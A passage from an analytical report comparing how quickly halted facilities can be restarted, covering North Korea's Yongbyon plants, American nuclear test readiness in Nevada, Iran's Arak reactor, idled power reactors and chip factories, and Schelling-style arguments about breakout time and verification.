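In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze all three plants and stop building two larger reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts. In return it would receive fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making weapons material. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, but North Korea did not have to dismantle anything until the new reactors were nearly finished.

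The fuel North Korea had unloaded from the small reactor that year also stayed at the site. Alvarez (2020), who visited with the first official American delegation, recalled a dormant reactor and a pool holding about 48 tons of used fuel, which contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six weapons.

The agreement collapsed in late 2002. The United States had accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, another material for bombs, and the oil deliveries had stopped. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor, and at the end of the month it expelled the inspectors. The reactor had been idle for almost nine years, but it was running again by late February 2003, about eleven weeks after the announcement.

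The stored fuel was more dangerous than the reactor. North Korea said it had finished reprocessing the fuel by the end of June 2003, while the reactor would have needed five or six years to make the same amount of plutonium. The breakout time therefore depended mainly on the reprocessing plant and the spent fuel in the pool beside the reactor.

Neither the IAEA nor the United States could accurately assess the plants at Yongbyon in 2003 because they had no access, according to a Stanford University history co-written by Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Hecker first visited Yongbyon with a private delegation in January 2004.

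The freeze did set the programme back by leaving facilities to decay. Part of the fuel plant deteriorated so badly that North Korea abandoned the building, and the two unfinished reactors no longer looked salvageable. Those reactors would have made far more plutonium than the small one. Their loss was probably the most lasting effect of the freeze, although the agreement had only required North Korea to stop building them.

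### Disabling the plants, step by step

In 2007, North Korea made a new agreement with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. It shut the plants that July and let the inspectors back in. In the next phase, it was to disable the plants and declare its nuclear activities in exchange for energy aid and the removal of some American sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program*.

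Disabling a plant meant making it harder, but not impossible, to restart. Daily NK (2007) reported in September that the disabling would be less extensive than the United States and South Korea had first planned. North Korean workers began the work that autumn under American supervision.

*Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (Hecker, 2008) lists the 12 steps as Yongbyon's officials defined them. Ten were complete when Hecker inspected the plants that February. The negotiators do not appear to have published a target delay for each step, so the times below are estimates from the report.

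| Plant | Step | Estimated time to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel plant | 1. Remove and store three tanks for dissolving uranium ore concentrate | About a year to restart the whole plant |
| Fuel plant | 2. Take apart and store seven conversion furnaces | Included in the same year |
| Fuel plant | 3. Remove and store two casting furnaces and eight lathes | Included in the same year |
| Fuel plant | 4. Bag nearly five tons of uranium powder for the IAEA to monitor | No separate estimate |
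| Reactor | 5. Cut out sections of cooling pipe | No separate estimate |
| Reactor | 6. Remove the wooden interior of the cooling tower | A year, according to the chief engineer, but Hecker thought much less |
| Reactor | 7. Unload 8,000 used fuel rods | Longer the more rods are out |
| Reactor | 8. Remove the control rod drives | No separate estimate |
| Reprocessing plant | 9. Remove the drive of the trolley that brings in used fuel | Months for steps 9 to 12 together |
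| Reprocessing plant | 10. Cut two of the four steam lines | Included in the same months |
| Reprocessing plant | 11. Remove the crane and door motors that let fuel rods in | Included in the same months |
| Reprocessing plant | 12. Remove the drives of the machines that cut open the rods | Included in the same months |

Crews could repair all three plants at once, so these times should not be added together. Hecker estimated that North Korea needed six to 12 months to restart everything as things stood in February 2008. Unloading the rest of the fuel and disabling or selling the fresh fuel in storage would have raised this to 12 to 18 months. At 6 kilograms a year, North Korea would produce 6 to 9 kilograms less plutonium during a delay of that length, enough for one to one and a half bombs.

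The fresh fuel was a large gap in the agreement. North Korea had less than a quarter of the fuel needed to load the small reactor, but it could probably adapt about 12,000 bare rods made for the 50-megawatt reactor. Bending those rods would have added several months to a restart, because workers would have needed to recast and machine the metal. Selling them would have added about a year. The American list of 11 steps included disabling this fuel, but North Korea wanted more in return first.

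The engineers also could not disable the reprocessing plant completely, because it still held about 80 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste and North Korea would need parts of the plant to make that waste safe. They therefore worked only on the front end, where used fuel comes in, and left the rooms that separate and handle plutonium intact.

Workers stored all the equipment they removed. Hecker believed that North Korea's leaders had decided to end plutonium production permanently if the other parties did their part, but had kept "a hedge" in case the deal failed. While the inspectors and American technicians were on site, North Korea could not have reversed any of the steps without their knowledge. The Americans had also installed radiation monitors to track the unloading of the fuel remotely.

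### How long the restarts took

In June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras, which went beyond the step on the list. The deal stalled two months later because the United States would not take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism until the two sides agreed on how to verify North Korea's declaration. In September North Korea said it had stopped disabling the plants and was preparing to restart them. PBS (2008) reported that analysts expected the restart to take at least several months. Arms Control Wonk's *North Koreans Reverse Disablement, Kinda* (2008) argued that the move was a serious signal but that little had physically changed.

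A verbal agreement on verification in October saved the deal only until the following spring. On 14 April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea left the talks and said it would restore the plants. It expelled the inspectors again. On 25 April it announced it had begun reprocessing the used fuel, and it later said it had finished by the end of August.

The reactor stayed off until 2013. In early April of that year, North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor, which experts expected to take about six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons*. Satellite images showed steam at the site at the end of August. North Korea had not rebuilt the cooling tower and instead cooled the reactor with river water.

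| Plant and type of halt | Estimated restart time | Actual restart time |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor, frozen 1994–2003 | Not published | About 11 weeks |
| Reprocessing plant, disabled 2007–2009 | A matter of months | 11 days, by North Korea's account |
| Reactor, disabled 2007–2013 | 6 to 18 months in 2008, about 6 months in 2013 | About 5 months |

These restart times are counted from North Korea's public announcements, and work may have begun earlier. Disablement seems to have added about two and a half months to the reactor's restart compared with the freeze. But counted from North Korea's 2009 promise to restore all the plants, the restart took more than four years. Either the disablement was harder to reverse than it looked, or North Korea was in no hurry. Outsiders cannot tell which, because nobody could inspect the work.

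North Korea had another route to a bomb by then. In 2008 its officials had assured Hecker that they had no programme to enrich uranium. When he returned in November 2010, they showed him a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which no work on the declared plants could have prevented.

The old reactor still runs intermittently. In late 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) discussed a recent shutdown long enough to suggest refuelling.

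### Freeze, disablement and dismantlement

A freeze leaves the equipment in place under seals and inspection, much like cold standby with outside monitors. In slides prepared in 2007 for a talk at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Hecker described Yongbyon at this stage as "readily reversible". Disablement removes or cuts enough parts to delay a restart by months. Dismantlement takes the plant apart until it would have to be rebuilt to run again, as is now happening to Germany's last reactors.

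North Korea bargained separately over each degree of reversibility. It told Hecker in 2007 that less reversible steps would require more from the other parties, and that permanently closing the reactor would require talks about a new power reactor. In early 2008 it slowed the unloading of fuel from 80 rods a day to 30 because it thought the other parties were behind on their promises. This delayed the expected finish from spring to late September, but the deal broke down in August.

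Parties that do not trust each other may have to begin with reversible steps, since neither wants to give up everything first. But the party keeping the plant can undo those steps if the exchange stops. At Yongbyon, the steps that would have added most to the restart time came last, and North Korea never completed some of them.

A ban on maintenance can make a halt harder to reverse without further negotiation. Yongbyon's officials told Hecker that a long ban would eventually make the plants impossible to restart. USIP, a US government-funded peace institute, had argued in October 2007 that such a ban would be an important commitment because North Korea had restarted so quickly in 2003. The other parties wanted the plants to decay, whereas owners elsewhere pay for lay-up to prevent it.

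Iran took a more drastic step at its unfinished reactor at Arak, whose original design could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled its openings with concrete, which the IAEA confirmed in January 2016. This made the vessel unusable, so Iran would have had to make or buy another. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said in 2019 that the country had secretly bought spare tubes for such a vessel, which would have made replacing it faster.

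The United States left the agreement in 2018. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, partly with centrifuges the agreement had let it keep or store. The Arak reactor had still not run when Israel bombed it in June 2025. The concrete was probably only part of the reason it had not run, since enrichment offered Iran an easier route to a bomb. Negotiators had judged the agreement largely by its effect on Iran's breakout time, a measure that some researchers now propose to apply to AI.

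### Staying ready to test in Nevada

The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped, 928 of them at the Nevada site. A 1992 law banned American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India, Pakistan and North Korea have since tested, which lifted the ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions, but is not in force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The American halt is therefore mainly a voluntary policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) explains.

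President Bill Clinton continued the moratorium in 1993 and reportedly told the Department of Energy to preserve the ability to resume testing. He also set a restart time of 24 to 36 months from a presidential order to a test. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011) describes most of the later changes.

| Period | Months from order to test | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
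| Before the moratorium | About 18 | Normal time to prepare a test that yields technical data |
| 1993 | 24 to 36 | Official requirement |
| By 2003 | Closer to 36 than 24 | Finding of several reviews, after staff had left and equipment had decayed |
| 2003 | 18 | Recommended new target |
| 2006 | 24 | Capability reached after extra spending |
| 2010 | 6 to 10 for a very simple test, 24 to 36 for a fully instrumented one, up to 60 for a new type of weapon | Estimate by a task force that included the heads of the weapons laboratories |
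| 2022 | 36 | Official requirement, for an existing weapon and limited instruments |

Congress had asked for plans to test within six, 12, 18 or 24 months. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American warheads, recommended 18 months. It wanted to give George W. Bush's administration a "reasonable level of flexibility", the Arms Control Association reported.

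Much of the apparent improvement by 2010 came from a change of assumptions. The task force assumed that a president would order a test only in a national emergency, and would then waive most safety and environmental rules. The Department of Energy admitted that its equipment and preparations had not improved. A National Academies study in 2012 found that complying with regulations would take longer than the technical work. Another treaty, which limits the size of underground tests, requires 200 days' notice, so the notice period alone exceeds six months.

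A simple test of this kind would send a political signal, but it would not show engineers why a warhead had developed a fault, which was the original reason for staying ready to test. NNSA also could not resume regular testing as before 1992, and had no plans to regain that ability.

### What the readiness programme kept and what it cost

By 2011 the readiness programme had designated 81 buildings and other structures, most of them at the test site. Its equipment included three large cranes for lowering a device into a shaft, a rig for drilling wide, straight shafts, and another for drilling back into the blast zone to collect samples. A 2010 inspection found the cranes in good overall condition, though they were more than 27 years old. The shaft-drilling rig had been in storage since the mid-1990s. A camera for inspecting the shafts was on loan to a Las Vegas museum, which had agreed to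 return it if needed. The tower for Icecap, a test planned for 1993, was still standing during a site visit described in the Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site’s New Role*.

Staff were harder to keep. A test required 411 key or critical positions, 59 of which had nobody assigned. The programme could call on a corps of about 74 retired and former employees, but the Department of Energy noted that their health was declining and that they did not know the current safety rules. NNSA says a standing order for the site requires a yearly review of the key positions, but in 2011 the last formal review was five years old.

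Staff got their best practice for nuclear tests from subcritical experiments, in which scientists use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. These experiments take place underground at the same site and need many of the same skills. The United States had conducted 34 by May 2024 and planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. One in 2006, called Unicorn, used a vertical shaft like that of a real test, as well as one of the cranes.

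The direct cost of staying ready to test was small. According to a 2002 Department of Energy audit, the planned budget was $10m a year, but reviewers thought this put the 24-to-36-month readiness target "at risk". Spending peaked in the 2006 budget year, and readiness has had no separate budget since 2010.

This figure leaves out most of the cost. At $200,000 per worker, filling 411 positions with people who did nothing else would cost about $82m a year. The readiness programme could spend far less because most of those people already worked on maintaining warheads and drew their pay from the budgets for that work. NNSA asked for $4.2bn for its research and engineering programme in 2026, but that programme supports much else besides readiness, so nobody can isolate the current cost of staying ready. Corey Hinderstein, a former senior NNSA official, put the cost of restarting for a single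 simple test at more than $100m, The Independent reported.

### The instruction of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would begin immediately. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. In *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump’s Remarks*, Moniz, a former energy secretary, pointed out that Russia had just tested new delivery systems, such as missiles, and that the Department of Energy is responsible for explosive tests.

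Trump later said that Russia and China were secretly holding underground tests. Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of experiments that produced a small nuclear yield, and in early 2026 they accused China of a very small explosion in June 2020. Monitoring data on the Chinese event are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

President Vladimir Putin said Russia would respond in kind to any test. He asked officials to consider whether to begin preparations but did not order them to start.

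The instruction led to little visible preparation in Washington. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said in January 2026 that the decision was the president's (Salem 2026, *NNSA’s Williams*). The next budget request included a 35 per cent increase for weapons but no line for nuclear testing (Exchange Monitor 2026, *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item*). In May the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said there was no need for explosive tests but accepted that the president could still choose to hold one (Salem 2026, *Wright*). A Senate committee then asked NNSA for a briefing on its readiness to test (Congressional Research Service 2026, *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*).

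By October 2026 the United States had still not conducted an explosive test. If the task force's 2010 estimate was still accurate, a simple test ordered in October 2025 could have taken place between late April and late August 2026. Either Trump had not ordered one, or the estimate was too optimistic. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) gave a minimum of 36 months, which would put the test in late October 2028 at the earliest, less than three months before the end of Trump's term.

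### Whether readiness helped the moratorium or weakened it

Readiness to resume testing may have made the moratorium politically possible. An earlier moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union suddenly began a large series of tests. The United States held an underground test two weeks later but needed until April 1962 to resume a full series in the atmosphere. When the Senate considered a ban on atmospheric tests in 1963, American military leaders supported it only on the condition that the country stay ready to resume them. Clinton attached a similar condition to the comprehensive ban in 1995. Officials who feared a faulty warhead or a surprise like the Soviet tests of 1961 could accept a halt more easily if they knew they could reverse it.

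But readiness to test did not win enough support for a permanent ban, and the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The moratorium continued after separate funding for readiness ended in 2010. By then, the laboratories could check warheads with computer models and experiments instead of nuclear tests. In 2024 the head of NNSA saw "no technical reasons" to test. Readiness therefore probably mattered most in the first years, before anyone knew whether these methods would work.

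Staying ready to test also gave other states grounds to see the moratorium as temporary. The United States kept the cranes, the shafts and a timetable for using them, and in 2003 its officials argued for shortening the timetable to give the president more freedom to test. The Heritage Foundation's *America Must Prepare to Test Nuclear Weapons* accepts that there may be no technical reason to test an existing weapon, but still calls for preparations. Putin's response in 2025 suggests how such preparations might spread between countries.

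The record gives this second reading only limited support. Russia and China did not openly resume testing when the United States cut its restart time to 24 months in 2006, and no state except North Korea has openly tested since 1998. A restart that takes years gives rivals a long time to respond, and they would almost certainly detect a large explosion. The United States also benefits from the halt, because it has conducted more tests than any other state and has better computer models. Hecker argued in November 2025 that resuming tests would help Russia and China catch up.

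The present dispute is mostly about very small explosions, which monitoring stations might miss. Until the treaty is in force, nobody can demand an inspection at short notice. From a distance, a permitted subcritical experiment may be hard to tell from a forbidden test with a tiny yield, so a state that practises underground to stay ready also gives its rivals reason to be suspicious. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear states to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites. In September 2026 the NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026). If such visits included the test sites, both countries could stay ready to test and still give each other better evidence that they were not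 testing.

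## Comparing restart costs, restart times and the credibility of each halt

The table below compares fourteen halts, with costs unadjusted for inflation. Restart times run from the first firm commitment to restart unless the table gives another starting point. Owners make that commitment at different stages, so small differences in restart time mean little.

| Facility | Reason for the halt | Time idle | Carrying cost per year | Restart cost | Restart time | What set the pace |
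|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | Owner's planned closure | 4.5 years so far | Not published | About $2.2bn, judging by its funding | Nearly 4 years so far | Equipment, then permits |
| Three Mile Island 1 | Cheap natural gas | 7 years so far | Not published | $1.6bn (budget) | 3 years (planned) | Grid connection, permits and equipment |
| Pickering 4 | Poor performance | 5.8 years | Not published | C$1.25bn | 4 years from the 1999 budget | Late designs, poor management and permits |
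| Bruce 3 and 4 | Poor performance | 5.7 years | About C$38m each (estimate for Bruce B) | C$720m for both | 2 to 3 years | Not recorded |
| Bruce 1 and 2 | Poor performance, and damage at Unit 2 | 16 years on average | As above | C$4.8bn for both | 7 years | Equipment |
| Browns Ferry 1 | Management and operational problems | 22 years | Not published | $1.84bn | 5 years | Equipment |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | Fukushima accident | 14 years | Not published | Part of ¥1.17 trillion for the whole plant | 12 years from the application | Permits and local consent |
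| Germany's last three reactors | Law | 3.6 years so far | None, as owners are dismantling them | €1bn to €3bn each (industry estimate) | 3 to 5 years (industry estimate) | No owner wants a restart |
| NXP's Austin factories | Power cut | 3.5 weeks | Not published | Not published, but $100m of revenue lost | 12 days to first production | Equipment checks and repairs |
| Gresham chip factory | Owner's closure | 9 months | Not published | $20m for the building, after the purchase | 7 months | Not recorded |
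| LHC, 2018–22 | Planned maintenance | Over 3 years | About $28m for electricity, plus staff | Not separated from other work | 18 months from the first cooling | Equipment |
| Yongbyon reactor, frozen | Agreement of 1994 | Almost 9 years | Not published | Not published | 11 weeks | Unknown |
| Yongbyon reactor, disabled | Agreement of 2007 | 6 years | Not published | Not published | 5 months from the 2013 announcement | Unknown |
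| Nevada test site | Voluntary moratorium | 34 years so far | $10m planned in 2002, without most staff | Over $100m for one simple test | 6 to 10 months in an emergency, 36 officially | Safety and environmental rules |

### Costs, delays and forecasts

Figures for carrying costs are mostly missing, because owners announce a restart budget when they need a loan or an approval but tend to include upkeep in wider accounts. Without upkeep figures, outsiders cannot use the break-even rule to judge whether an owner chose the right kind of standby. Rough comparisons are possible in two cases. Restarting Bruce 3 and 4 cost about as much per unit as nine and a half years of lay-up at the rate estimated for Bruce B. A single simple test in Nevada would cost at least as much as ten years of the readiness budget planned in 2002, though that budget did not cover most of the staff.

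Funding reported for a restart may cover more than the restart itself. The American Nuclear Society's *Will Palisades be the “comeback kid”?* puts the money secured for restarting the Palisades nuclear plant at more than $3.1bn, but this appears to include $1.3bn in grants that help cooperatives buy the power. Breakthrough Energy's *New horizons for nuclear power on the banks of Lake Michigan* reports that Holtec will invest $400m to $500m of its own money on top of $1.8bn from the federal government and Michigan, for a total of $2.2bn to $2.3bn.

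The time a facility has spent idle is a poor guide to how long its restart will take. North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon had been idle for almost nine years, yet it was running eleven weeks after the restart was announced. Palisades had been closed for only nine months when Holtec first proposed restarting it, and Holtec has been working on it ever since. Palisades is far larger, but it also needs approval from an independent regulator. The reactors that needed such approval took at least two years to return, and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 took twelve. Restarts at Yongbyon and in the chip factories took from a few days to seven months. Some delays are technical, since the LHC needed eighteen months to cool, test and repair its magnets even though no regulator held it up.

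Staff shortages are not the main cause of delay in any row. At Three Mile Island, operator training has run alongside slower work on equipment, permits and the grid connection. Losing staff would probably matter more at a facility with sound equipment and few permits to obtain.

Restarts tend to take longer than owners promise. Pickering 4 was more than two years late, and Bruce 1 and 2 were about three years late. Holtec originally planned to restart Palisades in August 2025. It moved the date to early 2026 (WSJM, *Palisades nuclear power plant restart delayed*), and by September 2026 it was aiming for early 2027 (Symonds, 2026, *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor*). Browns Ferry 1 returned on schedule, with the benefit of two earlier restarts at the same plant.

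By contrast, outsiders overestimated how long Yongbyon would take to restart, slightly for the reactor and badly for the reprocessing plant, which by North Korea's account took days instead of months. Two estimates are weak evidence, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a commercial owner has to satisfy lenders and regulators, while a state in a hurry can skip steps. The American task force of 2010 assumed its own government would do so. A government that relies on a rival's slow restart for its safety should therefore use a figure from the low end of the range of estimated restart times.

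### Which halts lasted

Declaring a halt permanent did not make it permanent. Entergy and Exelon each said they were closing a reactor for good, but new owners are now bringing both back. The United States, by contrast, kept the cranes and shafts at its nuclear test site in Nevada and repeatedly set targets for how quickly it could resume testing, yet it has not held a nuclear test for 34 years.

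Demand for the output better explains which halts lasted. Buyers committed to long contracts for power from Palisades and Three Mile Island 1. Germany's last reactors have no such buyer and no willing owner, so they would probably stay shut even if nobody were dismantling them. American laboratories found other ways to check their warheads, so they had less need for nuclear tests. North Korea still wanted plutonium in 2002 and 2009, and resumed production when its agreements failed.

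A restart time shows how soon a halt could end, but not whether anyone wants to end it. Outsiders can judge whether a power station's owner intends to restart it by checking for a customer and a loan. A rival government's intentions are much harder to observe and can change with its leaders, so negotiators focus heavily on what its equipment could do.

### Making a promise believable by giving up options

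In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described a class of tactics that can strengthen a negotiator through a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

His main example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer just refuses to pay more, the seller won't be convinced, because the seller knows the buyer would still gain at $19,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with somebody else and will forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. At $17,000 the buyer would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. The buyer now has a real reason to refuse, and the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

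The tactic works only if the seller can see the bet and nobody can cancel it. Schelling pointed out that the seller might pay the other party to the bet a small sum to release the buyer. Contracts generally have this weakness, because the people who made them can agree to change them. Governments that signed a treaty penalising a restart could likewise agree to drop the penalty, but their agreement would not remove the concrete poured into a reactor vessel, as at Arak.

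Physical sacrifices can still fail to meet Schelling's conditions. North Korea's reactor later ran without the cooling tower it had demolished, and Iran had secretly bought spare tubes for another vessel. In both cases, outsiders could confirm the destruction more easily than they could confirm how much capability the state had lost.

Governments also differ in their ability to make such commitments. Schelling noted that a democratic government may be able to bind itself through public opinion or a legislature in ways that a totalitarian one cannot, and that a totalitarian government may be able to use other methods that a democratic one cannot. Two governments that sign the same agreement may therefore not be equally credible.

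Dan Reiter, a political scientist, lists ways Schelling and others thought states could tie their hands, including binding alliances and brinkmanship. These make a threat to fight more believable. Dismantling plants, by contrast, makes a state's promise to stay stopped more believable but weakens its threat to resume if a rival cheats. If that threat is what deters the rival from cheating, dismantling could make the agreement less stable.

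### Schelling's nervous world

Schelling did not expect disarmed states to give up the ability to rearm. After several former American officials had called for the abolition of nuclear weapons, he asked in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) what would happen if a major war broke out after abolition. He noted that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939 either, and that the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended.

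He thought the useful question was how many nuclear weapons a government could produce, and by when, and that asking whether a country has the bomb was misleading. He had once suggested that Switzerland did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Abolition would change the production schedule, but governments could still build weapons because the knowledge, many of the people and perhaps some of the material would remain. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and a responsible government would have to assume that others had hidden some.

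In a crisis, each government would then expect its rivals to start rebuilding and would want to finish first. The winner might attack the others' laboratories and plants, or threaten to do so unless they let in its inspectors. Schelling concluded that a dozen or so countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of targets, so any war could become nuclear.

The model for this fear is the summer of 1914. Schelling's earlier book *Arms and Influence*, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), described how railways and army reserves formed a machinery of mobilisation that was hard and even dangerous to stop once moving. He thought the worst confrontation was one in which each side expects to win by moving first and lose by being slow.

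Schelling also saw a problem with storing a weapon's parts separately. An enemy can then disable a missile by hitting the missile itself, the warhead store or the road between them. Separating parts to slow a restart also makes the restart easier for an attacker to prevent.

He did allow for a better outcome. Former nuclear powers might deter each other by making it known that they would promptly rearm if another did. They might even agree to rebuild small arsenals together, under the inspections already in place for disarmament.

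Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling overrated what a state could achieve with a handful of weapons. If so, winning the race by a few weeks would bring less advantage, and states would have less reason to start it.

### Schell and Mazarr on the ability to rebuild

Jonathan Schell, a writer and disarmament campaigner, thought that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could sustain a ban on them. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) describes the idea and its critics in detail. Ford, who had worked on disarmament policy as an American official, found the idea useful for reducing arsenals but doubted that it could safely support abolishing them.

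In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, Schell accepted that nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb. A state that cheated would therefore gain nothing lasting, because its rivals would match its buildup. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint," he wrote. His proposed treaty would let countries prepare to rearm, up to a defined level of readiness.

Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on what he called virtual nuclear arsenals, proposed a faster version. States would partly dismantle their weapons, for example by removing the warheads from missiles, but keep the pieces. They could then reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

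Both proposals have a forerunner in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Because no international agency could defend its plants against the country hosting them, the report proposed spreading similar plants among the main powers, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs.

The critics raised several objections.

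- The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that only finished weapons deter, because "factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods". He also expected countries to worry constantly about falling behind in the speed at which they could rebuild.
- The strategist Herman Kahn saw value in an industrial base that could answer cheating, but thought zero weapons too low a number. A few hidden bombs hardly matter between two large arsenals, but could be decisive if nobody else has any.
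- Harald Müller, a German scholar of disarmament, warned that the institutions responsible for readiness would have an interest in preventing its final abolition.

Mazarr thought a race to rebuild was unlikely to end in a first strike, because states would not plan to launch weapons as soon as they had assembled them. Ford doubted that official plans would restrain a government about to lose a war. Schell had required that a country's capacity to rearm be able to survive any first strike. Some physicists thought deep tunnels could protect it, but Ford pointed out that the whole chain would have to survive, from material stores to missiles and communications.

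India and Pakistan are only a partial test of Schell's idea, because neither had promised to stay unarmed. In 1993 the head of the CIA said that both could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time, so each had the kind of deterrent Schell described. Yet in 1998 both tested weapons openly. The ability to build weapons let Pakistan match India, as Schell would have predicted, but it did not stop either country from testing.

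The American moratorium on testing fits Schell's argument better, since the nuclear powers stayed able to test and nearly all of them refrained from testing. But the United States also had little to gain from testing, so the moratorium does not prove that readiness caused the restraint.

Schell later wrote in *The Power of Abolition* that if Russia cheated on the ban, other countries could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear weapons themselves. Whether a slow restart protects anyone depends heavily on whether rearming is the only possible response.

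### A test of restart time

The following test is a simplification and comes from none of these writers. It uses four periods, all in months:

- **r** is the violator's restart time.
- **a** is the further time the violator needs, after returning to normal operation, to make a decisive gain.
- **d** is the time from the start of the restart work until the other parties detect it.
- **p** is the time they then need to complete a response.

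The breakout time is r + a. Once the others have detected the restart, their response window is r + a − d. Suppose they can stop the violator from outside, without restarting anything themselves, for example by cutting off supplies or disabling the plant. The response works if they complete it in time:

d + p < r + a

Let a = 6, d = 4 and p = 4, so the response is complete in month 8. The response succeeds if the restart time is more than two months. With a restart time of three months, for example, the violator makes its decisive gain in month 9, but with one month it makes that gain in month 7, and the response fails. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar condition in a model of an AI agreement.

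Slowing a restart by a month helps as much as detecting it or responding to it a month sooner, but only if somebody is able to respond. In December 2002 North Korea announced its restart in public, so the detection time d was zero. It said it had finished reprocessing its stored fuel by the end of June 2003, which gave the other parties about six and a half months to respond. They did not stop it despite the warning, though a longer restart would have given them more time.

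Even good evidence may not lead to a quick response. In Ford's summary, the weapons inspector David Kay argued that governments sometimes avoid finding a violation because they dislike the choices that would follow. For example, Allied inspectors ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles between the wars. This temptation grows as the planned response becomes more drastic, so p should include the time governments spend deciding whether to believe their inspectors.

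### When the response is another restart

Now suppose, as Schell did for a great power, that the only answer is for the rival to restart as well. Here p covers only the decision and the order to begin, and the rival then needs its own restart time. If both have the same restart time, the rival is running before the violator's decisive gain when:

d + p + r < r + a

The restart time r appears on both sides and cancels, leaving d + p < a. With the same figures, d + p is 8 and a is 6, so the response fails whether a restart takes one month or ten years. A longer restart for both delays the violator and the rival equally. If better monitoring and quicker decisions reduced d to 2 and p to 3, d + p would be 5 and the response would succeed at any shared restart time.

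| Situation (a = 6, p = 4, and d = 4 unless hidden) | Response ready | Decisive gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside response, r = 1 | Month 8 | Month 7 | Fails |
| Outside response, r = 3 | Month 8 | Month 9 | Works |
| Rival restarts, both need 1 month | Month 9 | Month 7 | Fails |
| Rival restarts, both need 3 months | Month 11 | Month 9 | Fails |
| Violator needs 4 months, rival needs 1 | Month 9 | Month 10 | Works |
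| Violator needs 1 month, rival needs 4 | Month 12 | Month 7 | Fails |
| Outside response, r = 3, first 2 months hidden | Month 10 | Month 9 | Fails |

Unequal restart times protect the faster party from the slower one. In the table, a country that can restart in one month can answer a rival that needs four, but not the reverse. Whatever the restart times, both countries can be protected only if d + p < a. When the condition is written for each country as the violator and the two inequalities are added, the restart times cancel, leaving 2(d + p) < 2a.

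Each government would therefore want to restart a little faster than its rivals, which is the race that worried Waltz. An agreement could try to set equal restart times, but the Yongbyon estimates suggest they would be hard to measure. Faster detection and decisions would protect both sides, so negotiators who expect to rely on a rival's restart should concentrate on those.

The test also assumes that the violator does not attack the rival while it restarts. If a few early weapons can destroy the rival's plants, as Schelling feared, the decisive gain comes much sooner and a is small. If Bollfrass is right that a few weapons would not be decisive, a is larger and even a late response may be enough.

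### Hidden restarts

A slow restart gives outsiders more time only while they can see it. Suppose the violator in the three-month example hides the first two months of work, and the others then take the usual four months to detect it. Detection now takes six months in total, so an outside response that would have succeeded comes a month late. If the restart stays hidden until the plant is running, *r* cancels even for an outside response, and the others have only *a* months to notice and act.

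Some restarts are much easier to hide than others. Holtec had to file its plans with a public regulator, and Constellation had to strengthen a bridge to deliver its transformers. A long restart gives outsiders many chances to notice it, so a larger r may come with a smaller d. But buying spare parts in secret, as Iran did, shortens the real restart time while the official one stays the same.

For negotiators, the most useful parts to remove are those whose replacement would be slow and easy to see. Monitoring also has to last, because once North Korea expelled the inspectors from Yongbyon, it had immediate access to the parts stored on the site, and nobody outside could watch the repairs closely.

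Owners who expect a long halt may choose cold standby to save money, which can also give outsiders a long warning before a restart. For a short halt, warm standby is cheaper but gives outsiders less warning. An agreement that required cold standby during a short halt might have to compensate owners for the extra restart cost.

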